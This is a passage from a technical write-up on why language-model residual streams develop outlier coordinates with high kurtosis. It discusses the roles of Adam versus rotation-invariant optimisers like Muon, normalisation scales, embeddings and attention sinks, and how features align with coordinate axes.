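The measure also differs from the one in the earlier experiments. A single vector with 768 coordinates can't have a kurtosis above 768, so a value of 23,142 must have been calculated from the combined activations of many tokens. Combining tokens can raise kurtosis even when no axis is special. If every token's vector is Gaussian but 1 per cent of the vectors are ten times longer than the rest, the combined kurtosis is about 77, and rotation doesn't change it. Some of the difference between the models could therefore come from variation in vector length across tokens. Measuring each token separately, before and after a random rotation, would show how much of the difference depends on the axes.

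### Whether the explanations compete

Residual connections aren't enough to cause outlier coordinates, because the models trained with SGD and OrthoAdam had these connections and still reached a kurtosis near 3. A larger experiment also supports this. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters using Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024. Muon averages the gradient matrix over recent steps and factors the result as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ contains the amount of stretching in each direction. It then discards Σ and steps along UVᵀ. If we rotate the residual stream, the gradient and the step rotate with it, so Muon doesn't favour any coordinates.

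| Training method | Excess kurtosis after 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 |
| Muon for the embeddings as well | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and two changes to the architecture | 0.04 |

The embeddings are the vectors that the model first writes into the stream for each token. Training only these with Adam left excess kurtosis almost as high as training the whole model with Adam. The two changes in the last row address the remaining sources of special axes. One replaces the separate normalisation scales with a single scale. The other inserts a learned matrix between the embeddings and the stream, so the two no longer have to share axes. With only one of these changes, excess kurtosis was 67 or 703, depending on which was used.

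The final model kept its residual connections and averaged 41.4 across ten benchmarks, compared with 41.5 for the Adam model. A longer run on a trillion tokens also stayed free of outliers. Park and colleagues conclude that outliers result from training choices and are not inherent to language models, but they tested only one model size.

These results are easier to reconcile if Adam, separate normalisation scales or embeddings trained with Adam could each introduce a preference for certain axes, which residual connections then carry to every layer. This would explain why a single remaining source can undo the benefit of removing the others. The independent-rotations experiment supports this account, because it kept both Adam and the residual connections but gave every layer different axes, and the outliers nearly vanished.

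He and colleagues found that scaling down what each layer adds to the residual stream made outliers smaller. This doesn't fit a simple version of the residual explanation. The scaling gives old activations more weight in the sum, which should make outliers worse if carrying old values forward were the main problem. They attribute the improvement to tokens' vectors staying more distinct from one another.

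Muon's advantage also depends on when it is used. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) compared optimisers for training from scratch and found that Muon gave the lowest ratio of largest to median activation. Higher learning rates raised the ratio for every optimiser. In fine-tuning, *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found only small differences. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four of eight benchmarks, slightly lower with Adam on two and about equal on the other two. Fine-tuning may be too short to shrink coordinates that earlier training enlarged.

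### Large coordinates and aligned features

An outlier coordinate need not represent anything about the input. If a coordinate has the value 60 on every token, it raises kurtosis everywhere but can't distinguish French text from computer code. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates were large whatever the text, and they suspect these coordinates don't correspond to any meaningful feature.

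A coordinate can also be useful to the model without representing a property of the text. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that large coordinates control the size of the others through normalisation. For example, the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has a root mean square of 1, so normalisation leaves it unchanged. If the last coordinate rises to 9, the root mean square becomes 4.6, and normalisation shrinks each of the other three to 0.22. A small learned scale can then suppress the large coordinate. Removing normalisation eliminated these large coordinates but made the models perform worse or train less stably. Giving the models another way to rescale their activations reduced the large coordinates without these problems.

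This can be reconciled with the evidence that models can do without outliers, because rescaling depends only on the length of the vector. A large component in any direction would have the same effect on the rest of the vector, and if it were spread over 1,280 coordinates, it would not show up as an outlier. The need to rescale could therefore explain why a model has a large direction, and the optimiser could explain why that direction aligns with a coordinate.

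Some outliers do have an identifiable role in the output. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) examined the last layer of many models and traced its outlier coordinates to a simple heuristic of predicting common words. The final matrix converts large values on these coordinates into higher scores for frequent tokens, and the other coordinates can outweigh them when a rarer word fits the context. Even these outliers act more like a default setting than like features that detect something in the text.

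Kurtosis can't distinguish one huge coordinate from many aligned features. Suppose 1,279 coordinates of a token's vector are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the last is fixed at 20. The kurtosis is about 74, even if every feature that varies with the input points in a random direction. A rare feature that lies exactly on one coordinate could also leave the average kurtosis almost unchanged if its values are ordinary in size. Testing whether features align with the stream's coordinates requires measuring the feature directions themselves, for example by computing N for the decoder vectors of an autoencoder trained on the stream.

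The residual stream can also have important structure that doesn't follow its coordinates. In 18 models, Guda found that the direction associated with the token the model was about to predict was 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions in which activations varied between prompts. Guda then removed the prediction direction, found the few remaining directions with the most variation, and scrambled the activations within them while the model generated text. The output changed after 1.2 tokens on average, compared with 22.9 for 12 random directions. The high-variation directions are defined by the activations and not by the coordinate axes, so a search for outlier coordinates would not reveal their importance.

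Adam may also help align features with neurons in MLP layers, alongside the nonlinearity, because it adjusts the weights into and out of each neuron separately. The experiments on the residual stream don't separate these two causes, since the stream has no neurons. A test would be to train the same model with Adam and with an optimiser whose updates don't depend on the choice of axes, fit identical autoencoders to the neuron activations and compare the distributions of N. The distributions should be about the same if the nonlinearity alone causes the alignment, but if Adam contributes, features should occupy fewer neurons in the model trained with it.
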